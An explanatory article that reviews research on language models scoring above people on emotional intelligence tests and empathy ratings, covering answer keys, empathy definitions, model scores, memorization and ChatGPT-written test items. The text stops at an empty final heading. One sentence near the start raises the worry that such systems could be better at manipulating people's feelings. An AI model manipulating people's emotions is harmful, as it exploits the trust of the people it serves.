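# Language models that outscore humans on emotional intelligence tests and empathy ratings

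## What do emotional intelligence tests and empathy ratings measure?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have outscored people on emotional intelligence tests and empathy ratings, two measures that psychologists developed for humans. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% correct on five tests, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), health professionals compared replies to 195 patient questions and judged ChatGPT's replies empathetic about ten times as often as doctors' replies. People who study the risks of AI care about these results because a system that reads and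 steers feelings better than humans do might also be better at manipulating people.

How much the results bear on that worry depends on what the scores and ratings measure. A test score is the number of answers that match a predetermined answer key, and an empathy rating is a reader's impression of a text.

### Emotional intelligence as an ability

The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced emotional intelligence as a scientific idea in 1990, and Daniel Goleman's 1995 bestseller made it famous with claims that went well beyond the evidence. Most research on it as a mental ability starts from Mayer and Salovey's 1997 model, which has four branches. *Emotional Intelligence as an Ability* (Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer, 2018) describes each one. Perceiving emotions means identifying them in faces, voices, pictures and one's own body. Using emotions means drawing on them to help with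 thinking, for instance by choosing work that suits one's present mood. Understanding emotions means knowing how feelings blend and how one turns into another as events unfold. Managing emotions means regulating them in oneself and others, for example by getting over anger quickly or encouraging a friend before something important.

The standard test of all four is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT. The original version has 141 items. Test-takers rate how strongly a photographed face or a landscape expresses each of several emotions, judge which mood would help with a given activity, pick the feeling most likely to follow a change of circumstances, and rate how well various strategies would work for a character in a short story. Scores are scaled like IQ scores, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in the human norm sample (Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues,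 *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, 2024).

Researchers still disagree about how many branches emotional intelligence has. Statistical analyses of which test items people tend to get right together have often failed to find "using emotions" as a separate skill, and many scholars now work with three branches. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) keeps four in the revised test but renames the disputed one "connecting emotions".

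This quarrel matters less for the language model results than what the tests cover. The five tests that Schlegel and colleagues used deal only with understanding and managing emotions. All five are written situational judgment tests, and no item involves a face or a tone of voice. The test-taker reads about a situation and chooses from a set of feelings or actions. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must say whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a new employee finds nobody friendly, and the options are to see old friends after hours, concentrate on the job, make an effort to talk to people, or quit.

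All of these are ability tests, with right and wrong answers. In self-report questionnaires, people instead describe their own emotional skills. Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer compare the difference to that between taking an IQ test and telling someone how high you think your IQ is. Some people have little insight into their own abilities, and some exaggerate them to look good. Scores from the two methods rarely correlate highly, according to Michael Robinson's review of the field (Robinson (2024), in *Ability-Related Emotional Intelligence*), and the questionnaires overlap so much with ordinary personality measures that it is doubtful whether they measure anything separate. "Emotional intelligence" in a headline can refer to either method, so readers need to check which one the researchers used.

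### Who decides which answer is right

Unlike arithmetic tests, tests about feelings have no undisputed answer key, so test developers have decided which answers are correct in three main ways.

Under a consensus key, the right answer is whatever most people choose, and test-takers earn credit in proportion to the share of a reference sample that gave the same answer. Mayer and his co-authors originally defended this method by arguing that emotional expression and emotional language evolved, so general agreement should indicate the correct answer. But when most people are wrong about an item, the method gives more credit for the wrong answer. Suppose a photograph shows a faked smile, and 70% of the sample takes it for real happiness while 30% recognizes it as fake. A test-taker who is fooled earns 0.70, and one who spots the fake earns 0.30. Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer use the fake smile to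 argue more generally that answers chosen by the majority are by definition easy, so the test cannot identify people of unusual skill.

An expert key scores answers by what specialists chose instead of what the crowd chose. For the original MSCEIT, each expert went through the test alone, and if 81% of them chose an option, a test-taker who chose it earned 0.81. Experts also set the key for the Situational Test of Emotion Management, the source of the item about the unfriendly workplace. Expert scoring should in principle fix the fake-smile problem, but it made little difference on the MSCEIT, where people's scores under the expert and consensus keys correlated at 0.98. Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer argue that items on which experts and laypeople agree should be removed, because they are so easy that they don't separate average people from gifted ones. Consistent with this, the MSCEIT distinguishes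 people well only at the low end of ability.

A theory-based key derives the answers from a psychological theory. The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, where Alfonso appears, uses appraisal theory, which holds that each emotion follows from a particular way of judging an event. Relief, for example, follows from judging that something unpleasant has ended. The emotion management part of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, another of the five, uses a theory of conflict management that specifies when it is best to accommodate, collaborate, compromise, compete or avoid. Each strategy is correct in exactly four of the 20 items, so a test-taker who always chose a kind-sounding strategy, such as collaborating, would score only 20%. The answers are only as sound as the theory behind them, and Mayer and colleagues point out that psychological theories fit the evidence imperfectly and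 that experts dispute them. For example, some theories class suppressing one's feelings as a poor strategy, but there is evidence that the harm depends on the social and cultural setting.

For the MSCEIT 2, Mayer and colleagues switched to what they call veridical scoring. Eight psychologists received manuals of 12 to 22 pages summarizing the research on each branch, discussed the items, and settled on answers as a group. The developers removed items the panel could not agree on. This is probably the most careful answer key in use, but it is still based on agreement among well-informed people, which is a weaker standard than "veridical" suggests.

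None of these methods checks an answer against what somebody actually felt. Mayer and his co-authors once tried "target scoring", in which test-takers judged how a particular person responded to a situation. They gave it up because it suits only some questions and because some people react oddly. Alfonso is fictional, so answers about his feelings can only be compared with what a crowd, a panel or a theory would expect of a typical person in his place.

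Questions about what to do are even less reliable, because a fixed answer key can't account for a person's abilities or goals. Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer observe that talking a conflict through is good advice in general, but someone who knows they handle such talks badly may do better to avoid one. Standing up to an unfair boss serves a short-term goal, while letting the matter go may serve a longer-term one.

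### Four things called empathy

The word "empathy" covers several things that usually go together in people. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what another person feels and why. Schlegel and colleagues note that some researchers use the term for the reasoning that ability tests measure. *Affective empathy* is feeling something in response to the other person's feeling. Compassion adds the wish to relieve the other person's suffering. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) draws on a review of 43 definitions that separates compassion from empathy partly on that basis. *Perceived empathy* is how empathetic a reply seems to whoever rates it, so it describes the rater's reaction and not, like the other three, the person who responds.

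People can rate a reply as empathetic even when its writer has never encountered them. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), undergraduates and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o wrote replies in advance to 20 short scenes. In one scene, you arrive at your parents' house, planning to finally tell your father how much you care, and learn that he has died in his sleep. Participants imagined themselves in the scene, chose a human or an AI source, and received one of five stored replies at random. The writers had never encountered the participants, so they could only guess what anyone in such a scene would feel. Participants still rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and reported feeling more cared for when they received them.

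Wenger and colleagues argue that an AI has no feelings to share and no genuine motive to help, which would leave it with neither affective empathy nor compassion. A reply can get a good empathy rating without cognitive empathy either, since a sentence like "that sounds incredibly hard" fits almost any trouble and can be written without understanding the particular one. Conversely, a tired doctor may understand a patient's message completely and be moved by it, but get a low rating for typing two curt lines.

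An empathy rating isn't evidence about the responder's understanding, though that may not matter to the value of the support. On the recipient-focused account, which Wenger and colleagues also set out, what matters is whether the recipient feels comforted and cared for, whatever went on in the responder.

### How researchers collect an empathy rating

In medicine, researchers usually take questions that real patients wrote in emails, medical portals or public forums, along with the replies that doctors or nurses gave. They have a chatbot answer the same questions, then show both sets of replies to raters, who score each reply without being told who wrote it.

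In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies of this type. Eight relied on a single question with a scale from 1 to 5. Only one used a validated questionnaire, meaning one that earlier research had checked against other evidence of empathy. The wording of the questions also varied in ways that could affect the ratings. Ayers and colleagues asked about "empathy or bedside manner". Another team asked how "empathetic or friendly" the response was, so a rater could honestly give a high score to a reply they found only friendly. Raters were blind to authorship in 14 of the studies, and the report of the other did not mention blinding.

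The raters in all 15 studies were also third parties, meaning that they judged replies to questions other people had asked. Some were clinicians, and others were laypeople, medical students or people standing in for patients. Psychologists outside medicine have often used third-party raters too. In Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, 556 participants read descriptions of personal experiences and rated replies for compassion and for responsiveness, defined as conveying understanding, validation and care.

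A third-party rater can judge whether a reply reads as caring, but the recipient is much better placed to judge whether it addressed what was really bothering them and whether it helped. Wenger and colleagues put participants partly in the recipient's position by having them rate replies on statements such as "Reading this response makes me feel comforted", first for imagined scenes and, in a final study, for events from their own lives. Ratings by real recipients are stronger evidence about support, although a person can feel understood even when the reply gets their situation wrong.

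Since one team uses a 5-point scale and the next a 10-point scale, reviewers convert the results into a standardized mean difference (SMD), which is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of the scores:

SMD = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

In an invented example, chatbot replies average 4.0 on a 5-point scale, doctors' replies average 3.2, and the standard deviation is 1.0. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which here is 0.8. A second study with averages of 7.6 and 6.0 on a 10-point scale and a standard deviation of 2.0 also has an SMD of 0.8, so the two studies agree. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, an SMD of 0.8 means that about 79% of the chatbot's replies score higher than the average doctor's reply. A large SMD should be read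 alongside the standard deviation, because a gap of only 0.2 points also gives 0.8 if the standard deviation is 0.25, and few patients would notice a gap that small.

### What test scores predict in people

People who do well on ability tests do somewhat better with other people, as they should if the tests measure social skill. Researchers usually express the link as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in one quantity that goes along with differences in the other. Robinson puts the typical correlations of ability tests with work performance, relationship quality and well-being at around 0.2, which is 4% of the differences, and calls them inconsistent. He cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) that found a correlation of 0.17 with helpful behavior toward colleagues and the organization,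 and essentially none (0.01) with harmful behavior at work.

The largest synthesis so far, *Robust associations of emotional intelligence with human flourishing* (2026), gives a more favorable figure, but one that mixes ability tests with self-reports. Tyler Robinson (a different Robinson) and Ethan Zell combined 62 meta-analyses covering more than 3,000 studies and a million people. Their abstract reports an overall correlation of 0.28 between emotional intelligence and flourishing, a broad category that includes mental health, adjustment and success at school and work. The link was weaker for the ability tests, according to Petrova's *Massive review confirms the connection between emotional intelligence and human flourishing* (2026). It was strongest where people rated both their emotional skills and their lives, and a general habit of rating oneself well would inflate the correlation there.

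School grades are the exception. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Academic Performance* (Sánchez-Álvarez, Berrios Martos and Extremera, 2020) found an average association of 0.31 for ability tests and 0.24 for self-reports among secondary school students. Another meta-analysis, whose abstract the news site Inverse reprinted, used data from more than 42,000 students and found 0.24 for ability tests and 0.12 for self-reports. Ability tests therefore do best against an outcome that depends heavily on exams, which may mean that they partly measure skill at answering written questions.

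That reading is harder to dismiss because emotional intelligence overlaps with general intelligence. Mayer and colleagues expect emotional intelligence to correlate at about 0.6 with other broad mental abilities, but they maintain that it still predicts grades, job performance and the quality of relationships beyond what those abilities predict. But Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer cite a meta-analysis in which ability tests of emotional intelligence added only a little to personality and IQ in predicting job performance, though they added more in jobs such as customer service, where managing emotions is part of the work. Robinson sums up the evidence by saying that the weak correlations often disappear once researchers control for personality or cognitive ability.

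Part of the explanation may be that knowing what to do is different from doing it. Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer write that someone with a good vocabulary and a sound knowledge of emotions can say which expression would suit a situation and yet fail to produce it. In *Ability and Trait Emotional Intelligence*, Babić Čikeš and Tomašić Humer (2023) found that among 331 university students, scores on two ability tests did not correlate with how much the students said they helped others, whereas self-rated emotional intelligence did. Since the students rated both their own emotional intelligence and their own helpfulness, a tendency to flatter themselves could account for some of that contrast. Petrova reports that Tyler Robinson and Zell themselves cite the language models' high scores as a reason to ask whether the ability tests measure practical emotional skill or the reading comprehension needed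 to follow a written scenario.

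## How well do language models score on emotional intelligence tests?

The high scores date back to the original ChatGPT. In January 2023, about seven weeks after OpenAI released it, Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave the free version, which ran on GPT-3.5, the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS). *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations* (2023) reports that it scored 85 out of 100, while French women averaged 59 and French men 56. An updated version scored 98 in mid-February.

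The LEAS describes 20 scenes involving two people, and test-takers write in their own words how each person would feel. One of the two is normally "you", but the researchers changed this to "the human" because ChatGPT has no feelings to report. Scorers grade each answer on how finely it distinguishes feelings. Physical sensations score lowest, followed by urges to act, single emotions and several emotions at once. An answer scores the full five points if it describes a blend of emotions for each person and the two blends differ.

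To compare ChatGPT with people, the researchers computed a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between a score and the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The French women averaged 58.94 with a standard deviation of 9.16, so the January score of 85 was 2.84 standard deviations above their average, and the February score was 4.26 above it. If scores follow a bell curve, a score 2.84 standard deviations above average is higher than those of more than 99% of people.

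These scores reward naming a range of emotions more than accuracy. The manual assigns points to emotional states but doesn't list right answers for each scene. Scores from software that analyzes the text of German answers have a correlation of 0.97 with scores people assign by hand, according to *Development and validation of a computer program for measuring emotional awareness*. A writer who names several fitting feelings for each person will therefore do well. ChatGPT's answers were wordier in February than in January. When a boss praised an employee's work in one scene, the January answer had the employee feeling proud and accomplished, while the February answer added validation, relief, motivation and confidence. Some of the jump from 85 to 98 may come from that change of style.

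Elyoseph and colleagues checked accuracy separately by having two psychologists rate how well the feelings ChatGPT described fitted the scenes. The average rating was 9.76 out of 10. ChatGPT also scored 24 out of 25 on five new scenes the researchers wrote, so it had not simply memorized the test.

### GPT-4 and the wisdom of the crowd

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models*, compared it and 17 other models with people on a test they had written themselves, the Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding (SECEU). It has 40 short stories, each followed by four plausible emotions, and test-takers divide ten points among the emotions according to how strongly the character would feel them. The researchers used a consensus key, namely the average division that 541 university students gave. The error on a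 story is the distance between the test-taker's points (a) and the students' average points (s):

distance = √[(a₁ − s₁)² + (a₂ − s₂)² + (a₃ − s₃)² + (a₄ − s₄)²]

In one story, a model airplane crashes a minute after take-off, and its builder notices a part she could improve. On average, the students gave 3.56 points to expectant, 3.09 to excited, 1.78 to joyful and 1.57 to frustrated. Someone who thinks a crash is mainly frustrating might give those emotions 2, 2, 1 and 5 points, a distance of 4.0 from the students' averages. That is a poor answer, because the students' distance averaged 2.79 over the whole test.

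GPT-4's average distance was 1.89, which converts to an emotional quotient of 117 on a scale like the MSCEIT's, higher than 89% of the students. The older text-davinci-003 scored 114, Anthropic's first Claude 106 and GPT-3.5-turbo 103. Three small models could not complete the test. Wang and colleagues counted only each model's best performance, and several of the weaker models needed worked examples in the prompt.

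GPT-4's score of 117 is less impressive than it sounds, because the scoring favors cautious answers. When hundreds of people divide ten points among four emotions, their averages come out fairly even. A test-taker who gave every emotion 2.5 points without reading the airplane story would be at a distance of 1.69 from those averages. On the other sample story that Wang and colleagues print, about a woman with a probably incurable tumor, the same answer gives 1.12. Both beat GPT-4's average, since a smaller distance is better. This may partly explain why Babbage and Curie, two much weaker OpenAI models, scored 100 and 102. *EQ-Bench* (2023) cites those two results as a sign that the SECEU does not separate strong models from weak ones very well.

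### An uneven profile on the MSCEIT

Unlike the first two tests, which each give a single score for a narrow skill, the MSCEIT covers all four branches of emotional intelligence. In 2024, Vzorin and colleagues reported GPT-4's scores on most of the Russian version. They chose Russian partly because GPT-4 had been trained on less text in that language, so it was less likely to be repeating answers from its training data. They asked each question in a new chat and ran the test three times. They left out the two picture sections because GPT-4 could not yet handle images well, so there is no score for perceiving emotions.

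GPT-4 scored between 117 and 128 on understanding emotions, which is between the top 13% and the top 3% of people. It scored 103 to 110 on managing emotions, a little above average, and 85 to 88 on using emotions to help with thinking, below roughly 80% of people.

Most of that weakness came from one section, in which test-takers judge which moods would help with a particular activity. GPT-4 scored 73 to 81 there. The other section on using emotions asks test-takers to relate physical sensations to feelings. Although GPT-4 has no body, it scored 90 to 104 on that section, about the same as an average person.

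The low score is hard to interpret. In both of these sections, GPT-4 changed its answer to 40% of the questions from one run to another, compared with 22% for the test as a whole. Many researchers also no longer count "using emotions" as a separate ability. Still, GPT-4 would have been rated gifted on the understanding branch alone, and the LEAS and the SECEU both test something close to that branch. But when Vzorin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain 25 of its answers about understanding, two psychologists classed the explanations for 5 of the 19 correct answers as meaningless.

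### Choosing the best and worst thing to do

Later in 2024, the German aviation psychologists Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues gave chatbots a test of workplace teamwork in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*. The test describes 12 situations, each with four possible actions. In one, you and a teammate are having a heated but factual argument about how to do a shared task. You could suggest a neutral colleague as mediator, postpone the discussion, refute your teammate's arguments until they give in, or insist on your own solution. The test-taker picks the best and worst actions. Each correct pick earns a point, and choosing the worst action as best or the best as worst loses a point, so scores run from −24 to +24. The answer key comes from 109 experienced team consultants and is not public, so the chatbots could not have looked it up.

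Each chatbot took the test ten times, in German. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, Microsoft Copilot 17.5 and the assistant from you.com 16.8, all significantly above the human average of 14.2. ChatGPT, by then running on GPT-4o, scored 14.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 13.9, neither significantly different from the human average. The human scores came from 276 applicants for pilot training, mostly young men, who took the test as part of their selection. They had a strong reason to try hard, and applicants like them tend to do better on such tests than the general population, so this was a harder comparison for the chatbots than most.

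In one situation, 59% of the applicants found the best action, but none of the five chatbots found it in any of their ten runs. Gemini and the you.com assistant sometimes picked the same option as the best in one run and the worst in another. A person who asked either of them for advice only once couldn't notice this inconsistency.

### Six models on five tests

In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and colleagues gave five tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They ran each test ten times per model, starting a new conversation each time.

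Two of the tests measure emotional understanding. The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU) has 42 items. In most of them, the test-taker decides what someone in a given situation would feel, as in the question about Alfonso and his departing supervisor. In six items, the test-taker is given an emotion and decides its most likely cause. The Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends) has 20 longer stories in which a character feels two emotions, together or one after the other. The test-taker picks the pair that best fits the clues in the story, such as a racing heart or a wish for the moment to last.

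In each of the 44 items of the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), the test-taker chooses which of four actions would be most effective for a person in an unpleasant situation. The other two tests are parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), and their scenarios are set at work. In the 20 items on emotion management, someone else is upset, and the test-taker chooses one of five ways to respond. In the 28 items on emotion regulation, the test-taker is upset and chooses two of four thoughts.

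In one of the regulation items, you have just completed a very important project, and your boss complains that you neglected your other work. You are irritated. You might think that you should have organized yourself better and worked on everything at once, accept that bosses are never fully satisfied, remember how pleased the client was, or think that your boss is always unfair and that you should consider leaving if this goes on.

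Psychologists who study emotion regulation regard acceptance and thinking about something positive as healthy strategies, and blaming oneself or others as unhealthy ones. Choosing to accept the boss's nature and remember the client's praise therefore earns one point. One healthy and one unhealthy thought earn half a point, and two unhealthy thoughts earn nothing.

This table gives the average percentage correct on each test:

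| Test | People | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-o1 | Copilot 365 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3 | All six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU (understanding) | 60 | 72 | 85 | 78 | 77 | 77 | 81 | 78 |
| GEMOK-Blends (understanding) | 67 | 80 | 87 | 85 | 87 | 83 | 90 | 85 |
| STEM (managing) | 52 | 75 | 83 | 79 | 75 | 76 | 80 | 78 |
| GECo regulation (own emotions) | 56 | 87 | 89 | 92 | 89 | 78 | 82 | 86 |
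| GECo management (others' emotions) | 45 | 82 | 74 | 75 | 68 | 67 | 85 | 75 |
| Average | 56 | 79 | 84 | 82 | 79 | 76 | 84 | 81 |

Every model beat the human average on every test. The GECo management result is perhaps the most informative. Even Gemini's 67%, the lowest model score in the table, is far above the 20% a fixed strategy would get, so the models must have been matching their answers to the situations.

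The two GECo tests also have the widest gaps, at 30 points each, possibly in part because of the wording of their questions. Test-takers choose what they *would* think or do, whereas on the STEM they choose what would be most effective. Someone who knows that brooding is unhealthy may still admit to it. People scored only 56% on the regulation test, where picking two thoughts at random earns 50% on average, but they probably knew more than that about healthy ways of thinking. A language model has no habits like brooding to report, so its answers reflect only what it has learned about good strategies.

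Some people may still outscore models that beat the human average. On GEMOK-Blends, the models lead that average by 18 points, or one standard deviation of the human scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six does better than the average model. On the STEM, the lead is nearly four standard deviations, so under the same assumption hardly anyone would do better.

The six models tended to get the same items right, with an agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Items that were easy for people also tended to be easy for the models, but this resemblance was weaker, with a correlation of 0.46. Mittelstädt and colleagues found the same correlation between their chatbots and pilot applicants.

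The study's human averages come from earlier studies, mostly of students, that the tests' developers published between 2008 and 2019, and the fairness of the comparison is open to question. News coverage has misreported where these averages came from. The University of Geneva's press release, *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, reports that the models scored 82% and says people took the same five tests "in parallel". Schlegel and colleagues recruited people only to try out new test items that ChatGPT-4 had written.

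### The same test in other hands

Other researchers' results on the STEU show that the lead depends on the prompt and on the people in the comparison. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* (Croissant, Frister and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo with three different prompts. With a single worked example in the prompt, the model got 24 of 42 items right, or 57%, slightly below the human average in the table. When the prompt also included all the earlier questions and the model's own answers, it got 31. When the worked example covered how the person would judge the situation before picking an emotion, it got 35, or 83%. That is above the human average and nearly as good as ChatGPT-o1, a newer model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering.

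*Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) compared models with 118 psychology students in Sydney, who averaged 71% on the STEU, well above the 60% of the students in the table. GPT-4o scored higher than the Sydney students, at 80%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet (73%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (71%) were roughly level with them. In the same study, all three models got perfect scores on the Strange Stories test, in which the reader has to explain white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings. The human comparison group for that test was children aged 5 to 12, so we can learn little from it about how the models compare with adults.

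A model may also lose points on the STEU for reasonable answers. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study by Dalal and colleagues in which people rated some of the answers that the key had rejected, and some of those turned out to be reasonable readings of the situation. If the key rejects reasonable answers, a score of 80 or 85% may be close to the highest that a sensible test-taker can get.

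### Faces and voices

The results described so far all come from written questions. The MSCEIT and the GECo also test how well people recognize emotions from faces or other nonverbal cues, but Vzorin and colleagues left that section out of the MSCEIT, and Schlegel and colleagues left it out of the GECo. There is less evidence on how well models recognize emotions from such cues, and the results are much more mixed.

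After ChatGPT gained the ability to process images in September 2023, Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, gave ChatGPT-4 the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. The test shows 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes and asks which of four words describes what the person is thinking or feeling. ChatGPT-4 got 26 right the first time and 27 the second, close to the British adult average of 26.2. Google's Bard got 10 and 12, where guessing would give 9, although both chatbots scored 97 out of 100 in the same study on the LEAS, which asks for descriptions of feelings in written scenes.

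Williams and Rosman found a similar spread among models from 2024 using Seeing Emotions in the Eyes, a test with 48 images covering six basic emotions. GPT-4o averaged 83%, compared with 67% for 200 master's students in Milan. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers compared only six averages on each side, one per emotion, so they could easily have missed a real difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 47% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. Gemini was better than the students at recognizing anger but recognized happiness only 6% of the time. GPT-4o recognized fear in only half of the fearful eyes, compared with two thirds for the students.

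Newer image results are harder to compare with human scores. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested 20 models on collections of labeled photographs of faces. The best general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, got just over 60% right overall and about 50% on the harder collections, often because the photographs were blurry. These scores measure agreement with the labels, and without a human average on the same photographs, we can't tell whether people would do better.

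*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) had models, including Gemini 3 Flash, rate the intensity of speakers' emotions in video recordings, and compared their ratings with the average ratings of human coders. In this kind of design, a model can match people but can't outscore them, because the human average is treated as the correct answer. The claim that language models beat humans at emotional intelligence is therefore based almost entirely on results from text.

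### Models from 2026

The models that Schlegel and colleagues tested are now about two years old. Scores for current models on the established tests are scarce, and researchers have mostly given newer models new tests.

The most recent comparison with people, *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026), tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on 137 social situations set in China. For each situation, the test-taker ranks three responses from best to worst and gets credit only if the whole order matches the experts' ranking, so guessing would give about 17%. The models averaged 75.1% and people 70.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored highest, at nearly 79%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71%, about the same as people.

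That lead of less than five points, down from 25 a year earlier, doesn't show that models have got worse or people better, because the newer test covers social norms and relationships as well as emotions. Its human group also consisted of only 14 adults, all university-educated, which is far too few to serve as a norm. The 2026 models probably do at least as well as their predecessors on the older tests, but the *NICE* result doesn't prove that they do better.

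The models' scores on *NICE* were uneven, as GPT-4's had been on the MSCEIT. They did worst on communication, especially on items about nonverbal signals and multi-turn conversations. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on a benchmark built for models, and also found that skill in one area did not carry over to others. *Quantifying the Affective Gap* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on sorting texts into 13 emotion categories, a much narrower task than any of the tests designed for people.

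## Do high scores show understanding of emotions or only skill at tests?

A model that answers "relief" when Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves may have worked out what the departure means to him. Or it may have read the question and its answer during training, or learned which options psychologists tend to favor. All three would earn the same point, so the scores alone cannot show what the models understand.

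### Could the models have memorized the answers?

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is a serious possibility for two of the five tests that Schlegel and colleagues used, the STEM and the STEU. *New Paradigms for Assessing Emotional Intelligence* (MacCann and Roberts, 2008) introduced both tests, and its online supplement contains the items. *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence* (Austin, 2010) listed as an advantage that researchers could get both tests and their answer keys for free, whereas the company that sells the MSCEIT scores it in-house and doesn't release the key.

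Models have memorized some psychological tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models and four widely used questionnaires, none of them an emotional intelligence test. The models recalled the questions accurately, could score them and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), researchers reworded questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. The accuracy of six models fell by 7 percentage points on average, and by almost 20 points in law and ethics. A 7-point loss would lower the models' scores from 78% to 71% on both the STEM and the STEU, still above the human averages of 52% and 60%.

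The scores also don't fit memorization well. Schlegel and colleagues link to public lists of all the items on the STEM, the STEU and the GEMOK-Blends, but copyright kept them from printing the GECo regulation items. The models led people by 18 to 26 points on the three public tests and by 30 points on each of the two GECo tests, though memorized answers should have helped them most on the public ones. Copyright doesn't keep a text out of training data, but it makes a widely copied answer key less likely. The models also missed more than a fifth of the STEM and STEU items, which would be odd if they had memorized the keys. And when Croissant and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to consider how a person would judge the situation, which shouldn't be necessary for recalling a stored answer, it scored much higher on the STEU than it did with a plain worked example.

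Results on other tests also suggest that memorization isn't the main explanation. Vzorin and colleagues state that GPT-4 was seeing the Russian MSCEIT questions for the first time because nobody had disclosed them. This is a reasonable assumption, but they didn't check it, and the English version had been in use for two decades. The answer key to the German teamwork test isn't public either, and three of the five chatbots still outscored the pilot applicants. Memorization may have added some points on the STEM and the STEU, but it can't account for the results as a whole.

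### The test items that ChatGPT wrote

Schlegel and colleagues also asked whether ChatGPT-4 could write a test. The model first took each original test, and the researchers gave it the correct answers to the items it had missed. They then asked it to write new items in the same format and decide which answer to each was correct. It wrote 105 items in total.

To check whether the model had merely paraphrased the originals, the researchers had 434 people rate the similarity of old and new scenarios on a 7-point scale. For 88% of the new scenarios, no original got an average rating of 5 or more. One of the closest matches was between a new STEM item, in which Karen feels lonely after her favorite coworker moves to another branch, and an original in which two longtime office mates lose touch after one of them takes a job elsewhere. The raters didn't see the answer options, so an item could count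 as new even if it called for the same solution as an old one.

Another 467 people took both an original test and ChatGPT's version of it, in five studies. The table gives their average scores and, in the last column, the correlation between their scores on the two versions. It also gives Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a test's items rank the same people. Alpha normally runs from 0 to 1, and psychologists usually want at least 0.7.

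| Test | Original, % correct | ChatGPT's version, % correct | Alpha, original | Alpha, ChatGPT's version | Correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM (short form) | 69 | 93 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| STEU (short form) | 63 | 62 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68 | 47 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| GECo regulation | 54 | 65 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| GECo management | 54 | 49 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
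| All five | 62 | 63 | – | – | 0.46 |

The two sets were equally difficult, as the study's abstract stresses, but only on average. ChatGPT's version of the STEM was so easy that it barely distinguished stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Its version of the GEMOK-Blends was much harder than the original, and on several items only a few people chose the answer ChatGPT had marked as correct. Those items may be subtle, or ChatGPT may have marked the wrong answer. People's scores can't be used to determine which, because they were calculated from ChatGPT's own answer key.

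The correlations are better evidence that the model knows something about emotions. If ChatGPT had marked answers arbitrarily, people who did well on the human-written items would have had no advantage on its items. They had an advantage on all five tests, although it was small on the GEMOK-Blends. But the model had just worked through dozens of examples with their solutions, so it only had to extend a pattern to new situations, which is easier than devising a test from scratch. The researchers report only how people did on the new items. They could also have given them to the other five models, which would have directly tested those models on unseen questions.

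### Which people did the models beat?

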